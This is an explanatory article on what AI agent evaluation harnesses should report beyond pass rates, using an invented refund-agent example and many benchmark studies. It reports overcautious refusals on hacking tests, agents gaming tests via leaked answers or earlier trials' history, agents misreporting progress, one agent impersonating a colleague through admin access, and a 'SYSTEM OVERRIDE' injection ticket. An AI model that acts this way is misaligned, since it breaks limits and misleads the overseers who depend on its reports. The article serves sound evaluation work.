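# What AI evaluation harnesses should report beyond pass or fail scores

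## What does an evaluation harness do, and what does a pass rate leave out?

An evaluation harness is software that tests an AI system by giving it a series of tasks, recording what happens, and grading and reporting the results. Companies run harnesses before releasing a new version of a product, government institutes run them on new models, and public leaderboards depend on them. The headline result is usually the pass rate, the share of attempts that met the success criteria.

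Many of the systems under test are now agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools, such as a web browser or a database, reads what comes back and chooses the next step. The prompts, tools and control loop that let the model do this are together called a scaffold, but many people call the scaffold a harness too. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, was written partly because an engineer complained that no two people at a conference had explained the words in the same way. It is simplest to use "harness" for the testing software and "scaffold" for part of the system being tested.

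The scaffold can also have a large effect on how many tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) a model uses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on the same 50 programming tasks. For a given model, pass rates in any two scaffolds differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

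### One trial, from start to finish

In a fictional example, a shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. Version A is in use, and version B is a candidate to replace it. The team runs each version once on each of 100 test tasks. A passes 80 and B passes 84.

Most of the terms for describing such a run come from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A task is one test, with a defined starting point and criteria for success. In one of the shop's tasks, a customer wants a refund on a $60 headset that arrived twelve days ago, and the shop's policy allows refunds for thirty days. A trial is one attempt at a task.

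The harness loads the task and builds an environment with a copy of the order database, a payment tool that moves no real money and, in most tests of this sort, a second language model that plays the customer. The copy has to be fresh for each trial. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by earlier trials.

Then the agent runs. The scaffold passes the customer's message to the model, the model asks for a tool call, the scaffold executes the call and returns the result, and so on until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on messages, tokens, time or cost. The steps it takes are its trajectory. The harness stores them, with every message, tool call and tool result, as a transcript. (Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, but it helps to have one for the path and another for the record of it.)

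When the agent stops, the harness checks the outcome, which is the state of the environment at that moment. An agent can end with the message "your refund is on its way" without having called the payment tool, so the harness checks whether the database contains a refund.

A grader then judges the trial with assertions, each of which is a single check. Anthropic's guide sketches nine assertions for a refund task much like the shop's. The ticket must be closed and the refund processed. The agent must have verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. It must also have shown empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it looked up.

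Ordinary code can make the first six of those checks. It is fast, cheap and consistent, but brittle. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, one grader rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 42% on the benchmark until a researcher found this and other faults. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. Grading empathy usually requires another language model with a written rubric. Model graders can handle open-ended answers, but they cost more than code and can grade the same answer differently each time. Human graders are slower and more expensive still, so teams tend to reserve them for checking the model graders.

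Real harnesses have the same parts under other names. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), builds each test from a dataset, a solver and a scorer, which correspond to the tasks, the system under test and the grader. A finished product such as the coding agent Claude Code can take the solver's place. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness, built at Princeton and elsewhere, that similarly separates the system under test from the testing code. A scaffold needs to offer a single function that takes a task and returns a response, and the rest of the harness stays the same whichever scaffold is used.

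### From 900 checks to one percentage

The harness still has to turn assertions into a verdict. Under the strictest rule all of them must hold. Under a weighted rule the combined score has to clear a threshold, and Anthropic's guide also allows mixtures of the two. After that come two rounds of averaging, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out: repeated attempts give each task its own pass rate, and the mean of those rates is the headline. With N tasks, m trials of each, and v equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail,

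pass rate = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ vᵢⱼ

The shop has N = 100 and m = 1. If each task has nine assertions, one run of version B produces 900 check results. The harness reduces these to 100 verdicts and then to a pass rate of 84%, losing information at each step.

When a grader inspects only the outcome, the pass rate leaves out how the agent got there, so a pass can be as uninformative as a fail. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) planted the correct answer to a test question where an agent could come across it, and in a matched condition planted a wrong answer in the same place. Scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer planted. Some of those passes came from finding the answer rather than working it out, and a pass rate counts both alike.

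The verdict then leaves out which checks failed. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather information on the web and make something out of it, counts a task as a success only if every check passes. The paper treats that measure as too coarse by itself and adds others, including the fraction of checks passed. For the shop, a trial that satisfies eight of the nine assertions scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.89 as a fraction, while one that fails at the first message scores 0 on both. The fraction is more informative, but it still doesn't show which check failed. If it was the identity check, the agent may have paid a stranger, which is the worst thing it could do, and still scored 0.89.

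The most harmful omission from a pass rate is how severe the failures were. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, reports on transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common violation for every model, but the accuracy scores did not show this.

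A fail also doesn't show why the agent failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts, in which nine models each tried 71 hacking exercises ten times. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model never engaged with the exercise. It sent hundreds of variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", mostly through the tool meant for submitting answers. Each of those attempts counted as a failure, and the institute acknowledged that it could not comment on whether the model could solve exercises it had never tried. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with several authors from the same institute, describes a similar case. Scores on another set of hacking challenges were unexpectedly low, and the transcripts showed agents declining key steps as "too dangerous".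 In some trials, the evidence doesn't settle whether the agent succeeded. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) recommends reporting these separately from the failures that the evidence supports, because a single non-success rate mixes the two.

Averaging over trials hides whether failures are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of its main criticisms of mean success rates. Suppose one agent always passes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, while a second has an 80% chance of passing each task. Their expected pass rates are identical, but the shop could route the first agent's 20 bad cases to a person and wouldn't know which of the second agent's cases to route.

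Last, averaging over tasks hides which tasks each version passed. B's lead of four could mean that B passed everything A passed plus four more tasks, or that B passed all 20 of A's failures but failed 16 tasks that A passed. Any number of regressions (tasks the older version passed and the newer one fails) from 0 to 16 is consistent with the same two pass rates. Agents with nearly identical scores can also behave differently. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a group of small web agents all succeeded on 34–37% of tasks, yet one was good at finding the right item and bad at completing the action on it, and another hardly explored the site.

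### Why agents made it worse

Pass rates come from an older kind of test, where they left out less. HellaSwag, a typical example, gives a model the start of a short description and asks which of several continuations fits. The record of a wrong answer is just a question and a letter, so a pass rate omits little about how the model got there. ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* notes that agents, by contrast, take many steps, interact with users and outside systems along the way, and are judged on the state of affairs they produce rather than on a piece of text. If a refund agent opens the wrong customer's order at step two, every later step builds on the mistake, including the steps that move money. Language models vary between runs in either kind of test, but for an agent a different early choice can lead to an entirely different conversation. Kapoor and colleagues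 note that agents often use hundreds of thousands of tokens in one trial. Almost nobody reads a full set of records that long, so people rely on the pass rate to summarize far more than it did before.

### What one number is good for

The pass rate is still useful because people choosing between systems need to rank them, and several measures together often don't produce a ranking. For example, B may succeed more often while A costs less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that most public agent leaderboards still rank by a single outcome score. The survey argues for other measures as well, but keeps task success as the primary one. Fixing one measure in advance also keeps a team from looking through many measures for one that favours the version it already likes.

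Pass rates are also useful for tracking how models change. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* is largely about the limits of pass rates, but it still calls them one of the key statistics in the institute's tests of models before release, because they show how abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity change from model to model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, makes comparability across models, versions and dates a principle of test design, and a stable headline figure is the easiest result to compare.

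A pass rate can also serve as a gate against regressions. Anthropic recommends a separate suite of tasks that the agent already handles, with a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop signals that something broke. This may be the soundest use of a pass rate, because it only has to alert an engineer, who can then investigate.

Rabanser and colleagues argue against relying on mean success, but they still average their own measures of consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall reliability score. They leave safety out of that score and treat it as a hard constraint to check separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. This seems right, since averages suit quantities where a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another.

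### Should the shop release version B?

A rule of "release whichever version scores higher" picks B. But the person approving the release cannot answer any of the following questions from the scores of 80 and 84 alone. Transcripts and check results already stored in the harness would answer some of them, and the rest need new trials or new tasks.

- Which checks did B fail in its 16 failed tasks, and did any of those failures pay the wrong person or the wrong amount?
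- How many of the 16 are regressions?
- In the 84 passes, did B follow the refund policy, or did it sometimes skip a step that no assertion covered?
- Would B score 84 again tomorrow? (Each version had one run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that published work too often rests on a single run as well.)
- Is 84% good for this job? A human clerk, or a ten-line script that approves everything under $100, might do better.
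- What does B cost per refund, and how long does the customer wait?
- Did both versions face the same graders, the same simulated customer and the same time limits?
- What do real customers ask for that none of the 100 tasks contains?

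## When a test fails, what should the report say?

Version B of the shop's refund agent failed 16 of its 100 tasks. If the harness records only pass or fail, anyone who wants to fix the agent, or judge whether it is safe to release anyway, has to open 16 transcripts and work out what each task was for. A few extra fields per task would save most of that work, and the harness already has nearly all of the information when it grades a trial.

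### What was the task testing?

Each task should have a short label for the behaviour it tests, such as "verifies identity before paying" or "declines refunds after thirty days", so that readers can count failures by behaviour.

The report's labels should be specific enough to separate different kinds of failure. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) evaluated customer-support agents on 668 simulated tickets, some of which tested whether they would pay money the company didn't owe. In one, the customer's message contained a fake "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" command ordering a $500 travel credit, and no agent paid. In others, an ineligible customer asked for an exception, and roughly nine in ten agents paid, even when they had the rule against it on file. A single label, "refuses payments that are not owed", would have averaged these results and hidden how often agents gave in to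 a plain request.

Labels can also describe conditions. Devanathan and colleagues marked tickets by whether the company's rule was new, unchanged or recently changed. Agents that searched the company's raw documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on new ones, because the old versions were still in the collection. Agents that worked from rewritten notes lost only 3 to 7 points. The simulated customers had labels too. When customers got a detail wrong and corrected it a turn later, pass rates were less than half of those with plain, cooperative customers, since many agents had already issued a payment or changed the ticket. (Each ticket had only one type of customer, so some of the difference may come from the tickets.)

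### A failure record

When an assertion fails, the harness should store which one it was, the value it expected, the value it found and the place in the transcript. This invented record describes one of B's failures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | 37: customer wants a refund on a $60 headset |
| Behaviour tested | Verifies identity before paying |
| Verdict | Forbidden action |
| Failed assertion | Identity check succeeds before any refund |
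| Expected | Identity check, then refund |
| Observed | Refund of $60 at step 5, identity check at step 8 |
| Place in transcript | Step 5 |
| Other assertions | 8 of 8 passed |

Showing the expected and observed values side by side lets a reader check the grader as well as the agent. The CORE-Bench grader rejected a correct answer because of rounding, an error that would have been easy to catch in a list of failures that showed both numbers.

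The wording of the assertion matters too. B verified this customer's identity three steps after paying, so it would have passed a check that only required verification at some point. Anthropic warns against grading the exact order of an agent's tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't foresee. That is good advice for most tasks, but this policy requires the identity check to come before the payment, because a later check can't stop money from going to the wrong person.

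A harness can record the step where an assertion failed, but the mistake often began earlier. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was another two-thirds of the run. An engineer who looks only at the last step may therefore fix a symptom. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) addresses this by giving each of 263 failures a primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supports, with a link to the trajectory. However, annotators can disagree about where a failure began. Wang and colleagues used a language model as their annotator, and in 41% of the runs they could compare, its choice was more than one step away from the step that human annotators had marked as decisive,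 partly because the two labels are defined slightly differently. Since the suspected origin is a judgement, the report should put it in a separate field from the failed assertion, which anyone can check.

### More verdicts than pass and fail

A failure record needs a verdict, and "fail" covers too many different events. The following scheme is enough for an agent like the shop's:

| Verdict | What happened | How to count it |
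|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | The agent finished and left the environment in the wrong state | Fail |
| Forbidden action | The agent did something it must never do, whatever the final state | Fail, with a separate count |
| Abstention | The agent declined to act or passed the case to a person | Pass if the task calls for it, otherwise fail, with a separate count |
| Timeout | The agent reached a limit on time, tokens or turns | Fail, with a separate count |
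| Infrastructure error | The test environment or an outside service failed | Rerun or exclude, and publish the number |
| Suspected grader error | The verdict doesn't fit the transcript | Keep the verdict until a person confirms the error |

One trial can fit several rows, so the harness needs a fixed order for choosing among them. Devanathan and colleagues' code first set aside infrastructure errors, then checked whether the agent lacked the company rule it needed, and only then attributed the failure to the agent's conduct. In the two test environments with few documents, the agent already had the right rule in most failures, so better document search would have fixed little. The shop should use the same order but check for forbidden actions first, because a server crash doesn't undo a payment the agent has already made to a stranger.

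Timeouts should have their own row in the report because they can be very common and depend on the time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. More than half of the failed trials ended in a timeout, ranging from 18% in one scaffold to 68% in another. With GPT-5.4 as the model, one scaffold scored about 20 points higher than another at the standard time limit. With up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. The slower scaffold could do the work but needed more time. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the job, and it might not be for a customer waiting in a chat window.

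Infrastructure errors cause the most confusion when a harness has no verdict for them. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), where language models run companies in a simulated supply chain, 22 of the 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed in the first round, as did 8 calls to another model, Luna. The software treated each failed call as an order for zero goods and logged it as a rule violation. Without a separate count, these failures would have looked like bad decisions by the models.

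The failures had different causes, so perhaps they should get different verdicts. Luna had hit an account limit of 20 requests a minute, and its failures stopped once the software respected the limit. Seven DeepSeek calls failed in the second round as well, each after the model had used its whole allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning without writing an answer. *MANGO Arena* counts these, like the other failed calls, as cases where the agent never decided. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of failures in agents that use tools, counts an agent as having failed if it exhausts its budget through its own behaviour. This stricter rule seems better for a product, because a customer gets no reply when the model runs out of tokens before answering.

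A crash can lead people to blame the wrong agent. Wang and colleagues searched the text of a public collection of failed runs that researchers use to test methods of assigning blame. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator (the agent that directs the others), which stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the runs blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25.

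### Abstaining and guessing

A plain pass rate scores both abstentions and wrong answers as zero, so guessing always raises the expected score, however small the chance of being right. If wrong answers lose a point and abstentions score zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall that uses the second rule for its main score. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

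hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of a model's non-correct responses that were wrong answers, so it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The differences between leading models in autumn 2026 were very large:

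| Model and effort setting | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 28 October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 28 October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 28 October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 28 October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 17 November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 17 November | 59% |

The October figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The denominator excludes questions the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were wrong.

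The rate can reverse a ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate works out to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's main score of 48 and 50% rate imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100. Opus would rank higher on pass rate, but Carbon won on the main score, 54 to 48, because it made far fewer false statements.

A low rate isn't an achievement by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%. Knowledgeable models also aren't always cautious. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but its main score of 67 implies that it guesses more than half the time when it doesn't know. A report should include both numbers.

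When an agent guesses, it acts on the guess. Devanathan and colleagues removed from a company's documents the clause that named the team responsible for a certain kind of request. The right response was to leave the field alone or hand the ticket to a person. The agents built by six of the seven models failed every such ticket. They sent the requests to a team named only in a retired note and told the customers that the matter was being handled. A refund suite needs some tasks like this, where the policy doesn't cover the request and the only way to pass is to stop. It also needs tasks where the policy is clear, so that an agent can't pass by referring everything to a person.

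### When the test is at fault

A failed assertion may also mean that the test is wrong. The largest recent example comes from *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark's tasks come from the histories of real software projects. An agent has to add a feature so that new tests pass and existing functions still work. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding serious flaws in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

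The audit began with an automated filter, which examined each task's instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code ran tests and investigated the failed attempts, repeating this several times. A researcher then made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed a view from the problem statement, tests and reference solution before using the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

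The flaws were of four main kinds:

- Overly strict tests demanded details of implementation that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions.
- Underspecified prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests checked too little of the feature, so incomplete solutions could pass.
- Misleading prompts pointed towards the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests.

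OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, because both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

Broken tests produce undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures, so the models were not necessarily better than their scores. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587 of the 731 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones (56 by the lower count of broken tasks). An audit of only the failures will miss these undeserved passes.

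Buchanan and colleagues also found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, although people and language models had reviewed them before release. In one task, the tests required the agent to leave every byte of a database file unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. After repairs, mostly to the tests, pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%.

Those five tasks illustrate a warning sign. According to Anthropic, when a leading model never passes a task in 100 trials, the task is usually broken. An agent with a 3% chance of success per trial would pass at least once in 100 trials about 95% of the time, so 100 straight failures indicate that success is close to impossible. Few tasks that a person designed to be doable are that hard for a current model, but a test that looks for a file at a location the instructions never gave fails every agent. Some zero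 scores do reflect a task's difficulty. On Terminal-Bench, certain tasks stayed unsolved even when agents had 32 times the normal time.

To tell the two apart, a team can first run a reference solution through the grader. If the solution fails, the task is broken. If it passes, the grader may still be too strict, because people often write tests around one particular solution, and that solution will pass. Someone then has to read a few of the rejected attempts. Before using their graders, Devanathan and colleagues required them to pass a rule-following scripted agent on every ticket and to reject every result in which the researchers had deliberately altered a field or an action.

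### B's sixteen failures

In the invented example, the shop's team goes through B's failures and assigns a verdict to each:

| Verdict | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong outcome: the database is in the wrong state | 7 |
| Forbidden action: the agent paid before the identity check | 4 |
| Grader error, confirmed: the grader rejected a valid solution | 3 |
| Infrastructure error: the test environment crashed | 2 |

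The team now has three possible pass rates for the same run:

| Treatment | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| As run | 84/100 | 84% |
| Without the crashes | 84/98 | 85.7% |
| Without the crashes, grader errors corrected | 87/98 | 88.8% |

The last figure is the best estimate of B's success rate on these tasks only if all 84 passes are sound, and nobody has checked them. The team read only the failures, so it could only correct the rate upwards. If the grader also accepted three bad solutions, the corrected rate falls back to 84/98.

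Leaving out the crashes also means assuming that B would have done about as well on those two tasks as on the rest. That may be false if long, difficult conversations are more likely to crash, which machine limits can cause. Counting all 100 tasks and correcting the grader errors, B's pass rate must be between 87%, if it would have failed both, and 89%, if it would have passed both. Rerunning the two tasks would settle the matter with little effort.

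The four early payments probably matter more to the release decision than any of these percentages. They occurred in 4 of 98 completed trials, and each kind of payment like this could let a thief collect someone else's refund. The seven wrong database states also need fixing, but the forbidden payments may be reason enough to hold B back until an engineer blocks the payment tool from running before the identity check.

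### Choosing the exclusions in advance

B first led version A by 4 points. After the corrections it appears to lead by 8.8, although neither agent has changed, because the team corrected B's score and left A's at 80%. A's 20 failures may also include crashes and grader errors. The grader wrongly rejected three of B's solutions, so it may well have wrongly rejected some of A's.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. People investigate results that surprise them, and a team that has spent months on B will be more surprised by B's failures. The comparison will be biased even if each correction is right.

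Correcting a benchmark can affect some systems much more than others. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original and the repaired Terminal-Bench. The overall ranking hardly changed, but one agent gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Some repairs had made tests stricter. Comparing one agent's score on the repaired benchmark with the others' scores on the original would have been misleading.

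The remedy is to write the rules before the run and apply them to every system. For the shop, this means defining which error messages count as infrastructure errors, who can overrule the grader, and what evidence they need. Reviewers should not know which version produced a transcript, and they should read a sample of passes as well as the failures. When they confirm a grader error, the team corrects the grader and regrades all the stored trials of both versions. Reviewers have to confirm each case because automated flags are often wrong. The maintainers eventually repaired only 57% of the tasks that the Terminal-Bench audit software flagged.

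The rules should also cover retries. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents on electrical engineering problems, retries a trial only when the infrastructure failed. If it also retried the agent's own failures, an agent with an 80% chance of passing on each attempt would reach 96% with a single retry. The benchmark records how many attempts each result took and why the earlier ones failed, and it publishes scores with and without retries.

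Finally, the report should show how many planned trials have no score. *From Evidence to Action* defines coverage as the number of scored trials divided by the number planned. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 trials had scores, or 99.47%. The other 11 count neither as refusals nor as successful restraint. This is sensible because an agent that crashed before it could do harm has the same empty record as one that chose not to. The shop's coverage for B is 98%. If A's turned out to be 85%, the team would need to find out why before comparing the two.

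## What can the transcript show that the final result cannot?

The shop's team has read the transcripts of B's 16 failures and none of its 84 passes. In each pass the database ended up in the right state, but B may have skipped a step that the test order happened not to need.

Many graders would miss a broken procedural rule. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a fairly careful grader, described in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026). The harness replays the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, does the same with the task designer's solution, and requires the two resulting databases to match exactly. Depending on the task, it may also check for required tool calls, in any order, and for certain facts in the agent's messages. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 trials in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score under this grader. In 48 of them (83%), the agent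 had broken at least one procedural rule, such as a rule to get confirmation or to use a particular tool.

### Rules about the path

A harness can check the path with assertions, just as it checks the outcome. The simplest kind requires or forbids a tool call. An order constraint compares the positions of two calls. In *AgentLTL* (2026), Elkoussy and Perez write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before or after what. One of their examples is

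G(search → F cite)

G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step", so every search must eventually lead to a citation. The shop already has an order constraint, which puts the identity check before any refund. Ordinary code can test both rules against the list of tool calls. Each rule has a weight, and the weights produce a score:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules)

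The logic doesn't supply the weights, and the score depends heavily on them, so the report should list the broken rules as well.

Elkoussy and Perez also use grounding rules, which require every name, number or file path in the final answer to appear in a tool result. In their example, two runs give the same correct answer to a question about a codebase, but in one the agent searched the code and read the file, and in the other it answered from memory without using any tools. A refund agent that quotes the thirty-day limit without opening the policy is also answering from memory, and its answer will be wrong once the shop changes the limit.

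Some violations are in what the agent tells the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, make four comparisons:

- what the policy requires and what the agent did
- what the policy requires and what the agent told the customer about it
- what the tools returned and what the agent reported
- what the agent claimed to have done and what it did

Three models tested on τ-bench committed violations in 27–78% of their successful runs, depending on the model and the type of task. The count also includes failures of service, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered, and a language model made the judgements.

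*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses ordinary code to grade the steps an agent takes. Its 47 simulated cases come from real work by patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, the agent must get a patient a new walker, which involves finding out which insurance plan pays, obtaining a prescription and placing the order. The agent can take any route, but at each action the code checks whether the agent has the patient's permission and evidence for the facts it is using, and whether the case prohibits the action.

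Fourteen models made 1,974 runs. The agent reached every required outcome in 921 of them, but it broke a rule along the way in 254 of those (28%). It acted without a necessary permission in 164 runs, acted or made a statement without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88, with some overlap. Counting rule violations also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but both passed 52.5% when a pass also required following the rules.

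The figures of 28%, 27–78% and 83% come from different rulebooks, so they can't be compared. A high figure can mean careless agents or overly strict rules, so a count for each rule is more useful than the share of trials with any violation. The *BABA-Bench* figure is the most convincing because expert advocates specified the prohibited actions and the grade doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

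### Comparing with a reference path

Another method is to measure how closely the agent followed a reference solution. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines the usual measures. Exact match requires the same calls in the same order. In-order match allows extra calls, and any-order match also ignores the order. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's calls that the agent made.

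Suppose the shop's reference path is: find the order, verify identity, read the policy, refund, confirm. Here is how three invented trials would score:

| Trial | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall | Identity check before refund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies identity first, then finds the order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Verifies identity after the refund | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
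| Also looks up the delivery date before the refund | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | Yes |

The first trial is harmless and the second could send money to a thief, but they get the same scores on all five measures. The third agent was more careful than the reference but has the lowest precision. Only the last column, which checks a single order constraint, identifies the dangerous trial.

The table supports Anthropic's warning against grading exact sequences of steps when many paths are valid. In one τ²-bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, though its solution was better for the customer.

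Some harnesses use a reference that allows more than one route. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that combine several data sources, runs the agent's tool calls again and compares the information they return, so different sequences can pass. It separately checks whether the agent used sources that the task had ruled out. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build the reference from at least five passing runs of the same task, leaving out the run they are scoring. They merge these runs into a map whose branches are the routes that worked.

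Sahoo and colleagues used their map to score 1,136 passing runs by coding agents. They called 122 of them (10.7%) "Lucky Passes", which involved blind retries, repeatedly breaking and repairing the code, or finishing without testing. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, and some models moved as many as five places when ranked by process quality instead of pass rate.

This is useful to an engineer, but it would be a poor condition for passing. A patch can work even if the attempts before it were clumsy, and the cut-off for a lucky pass is partly a convention. A good solution that no earlier run had tried would also lose points for being unfamiliar.

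A harness should therefore fail a trial for its path only when the path would be unacceptable even with the right outcome. In the shop, a trial should fail if the agent issues a refund too early, even if the customer turns out to be genuine, but it should not fail because the agent read the policy before finding the order. The harness can report the rest of the path, such as retries, detours and the sequence of lookups, without letting it affect the verdict.

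### Detours and missed warnings

Counting steps is easy, but a count of 15 means little unless the reader knows how many the task needed. *DetourBench* (2026) uses simulated environments small enough for a program to search every possible route and find the shortest one. For a successful trial,

path efficiency = steps on the shortest route / steps the agent took

so an agent that takes 15 steps where 12 would do scores 0.8. Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each. On eight of the tasks every attempt succeeded, so the pass rate couldn't separate the models at all. Their path efficiency on those tasks still differed by 0.07 to 0.19, several times the variation between one model's own repeats.

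The same search measures how far a failed agent was from finishing. In 95 of the 99 failures, the agent ran out of steps, and in 47 of those it was within two steps of the goal. The search gives no distance for an agent that has made an irreversible mistake, because no number of further steps would complete the task.

A real shop can't compute its shortest route this way, so it would have to count something simpler, such as repeated or invalid calls. That would miss a lot, because in the *DetourBench* trials that ran out of steps, only 7.6% of the steps were duplicates or invalid. The rest were valid calls that the agent hadn't made before. The shortest route also assumes perfect knowledge of where everything is, so an agent without that knowledge needs some detours to find things.

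Some extra steps are useful, especially those in which an agent checks its work or recovers from an error. Wang and colleagues looked for missed chances to recover in their 95 failed runs. In 72% of those runs, the transcript contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

In another published run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A grader that checks for the downloaded code would correctly record a failure, but it wouldn't detect that the agent had renamed its account and never changed the name back.

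### What 21,730 runs contained

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 trials. They analyzed 2,184 of the transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to flag transcripts that meet written criteria. People who checked samples of the flags agreed with 87–100% of them, though checking only flags can't show what Docent missed.

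Three of the benchmarks provided figures for both failed and successful trials. AssistantBench sets research tasks on the web, SciCode asks for scientific programs, and CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published results. (SciCode tasks are so hard that a trial counts as successful here if the agent passed any part of one.)

| Docent's flag | AssistantBench: failed / successful | SciCode: failed / successful | CORE-Bench: failed / successful |
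|---|---|---|---|
| Error in using a tool | 32% / 25% | 98% / 100% | 90% / 84% |
| Violated an instruction | 67% / 45% | 11% / 0% | 63% / 28% |
| Hit a barrier in the environment | 56% / 2% | 44% / 28% | 40% / 11% |

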